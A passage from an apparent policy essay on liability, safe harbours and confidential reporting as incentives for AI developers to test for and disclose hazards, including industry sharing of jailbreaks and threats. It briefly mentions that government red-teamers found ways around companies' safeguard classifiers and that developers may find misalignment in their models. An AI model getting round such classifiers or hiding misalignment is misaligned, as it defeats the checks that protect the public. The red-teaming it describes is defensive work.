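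Suppose a test after launch costs almost nothing and is almost certain to reveal any harm. If the maker tests, finds harm and withdraws the cream, it owes $3m to people already hurt. If it does not test, it keeps selling until its potential liability reaches $400m, but there is only a 0.7% chance that outside researchers will ever link the injuries to the cream, so its expected cost is $2.8m. The maker expects to save $0.2m by not testing, although a cheap test could have prevented nearly all the harm.

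Stricter liability would not help if it applied equally whether or not a company tests, because it would raise the $3m liability with testing and the $2.8m liability without it in the same proportion. Dana considers making liability stricter only for companies whose hazards outsiders discover, but expects strong political opposition. He would instead reduce liability for companies that test. In his example, a 7% cut would bring the $3m below $2.8m.

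A discount for testing after sale could lead some companies to drop the tests they used to run before sale. Those tests are the only ones that can reveal a hazard before it reaches customers. Dana would therefore require both kinds of testing.

Dana's proposal would also change how companies respond to each other. Today, if two companies sell similar sunscreens, each would rather let the other pay for the research. Under his scheme, if only one tested and found harm, the other would face the lawsuits without protection, which gives it a reason to join. Published research on one product also makes it easier to trace harm from similar ones. Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Because the earliest participants have the least reason to join, Dana suggests giving them the most relief.

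### Whether safe harbours excuse wrongdoing

Several proposals for AI resemble Dana's. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour against liability that arises from reporting risks, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. Kierans and colleagues would cap the liability of developers that a federal body had certified as safe, as a 1957 law does for nuclear accidents. They acknowledge that such a cap would not limit the accident itself.

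One objection to these schemes is that they let companies off for harm they caused. In the hospital example with strict liability and uncertain tracing, cutting damages by just over a third would make publishing cheaper than silence. Victims would collect slightly less than $10m in total, about what a silent developer would have paid them, but they would suffer $25m of harm instead of $50m. But if the developer would have published anyway, the discount would cost victims about $5m without preventing any harm.

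Supporters of safe harbours answer the objection with conditions. Dana would block only claims that a company had tested or monitored too little. A company would remain fully liable if it knew of a danger and failed to act, or if it misled regulators or the public. The government would oversee the tests, and the public could see the main results. Every company would have to carry insurance. Instead of reducing liability for companies that tested, the state could subsidise their premiums, so that injured people would still receive compensation. Dana admits that the subsidies would cost public money and that industries have often captured such programmes.

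These conditions would limit what frontier developers gain from Dana's scheme. These developers already test heavily, and much of their legal exposure comes from releasing models despite dangers they had found. The scheme would leave that liability in place and mainly reward them for looking for hazards they had not thought to test for.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more cautious about protecting developers from liability. They warn that giving broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think protection is most justified when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not have prevented. Such narrow protection might make it safer to publish some findings about dangerous capabilities, but it would not help with findings of misalignment, where no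 user has done anything wrong.

They are more willing to protect auditors and outside researchers, who may fear lawsuits or lose their accounts for testing a model. To qualify, people would have to show that they had acted in good faith, disclosed flaws responsibly and not misused sensitive information. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in this protection.

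A safe harbour for developers would probably work better if it depended on how they responded to a finding rather than how serious it was. An exclusion for serious harm, like the one in the EPA's self-audit policy, would leave the most important findings unprotected.

### Telling governments and rivals

A developer can also report a finding without making it public. Kolt and colleagues propose sending details of how a model was built only to governments. Findings about the model's risks, including near misses, would also go to other developers and independent experts. Some reports to other developers might omit the company's name, although the recipients could sometimes guess it from the test.

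Confidential reports avoid most of the danger that attackers will exploit the findings and some of the damage to a developer's reputation, and they can still lead to fixes. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of the classifiers that help guard their models. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. But a hospital cannot use a report it never sees to protect itself, and a company that reports privately gets less public credit for honesty. Governments would also have to keep the reports secure.

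Voluntary promises to report can be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The review called the language vague and scored it 50%. Because the promise covers only unmitigated risks, it would not apply if the developer believed its safeguards were good enough, even if the model's underlying ability was alarming.

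Developers have made firmer arrangements to share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement that members of this industry body signed in March 2025. Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The categories include models' ability to act autonomously but do not explicitly mention misalignment. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes. The forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples.

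Sharing of this kind gives silent rivals less of an advantage if developers who contribute nothing also receive nothing. Kolt and colleagues propose this rule, along with deposits that developers would get back gradually as they kept reporting in good faith. The rule works best for findings that help rivals fix their own models. It gives a developer less reason to admit an embarrassing fault that only its own model has.

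The forum also argues that sharing information should not create a legal duty to report it to the government, because companies would share less if it did. They probably would, but without that duty, six companies could know about a danger that no government had heard of. Kolt and colleagues' plan avoids this by sending governments the same findings.
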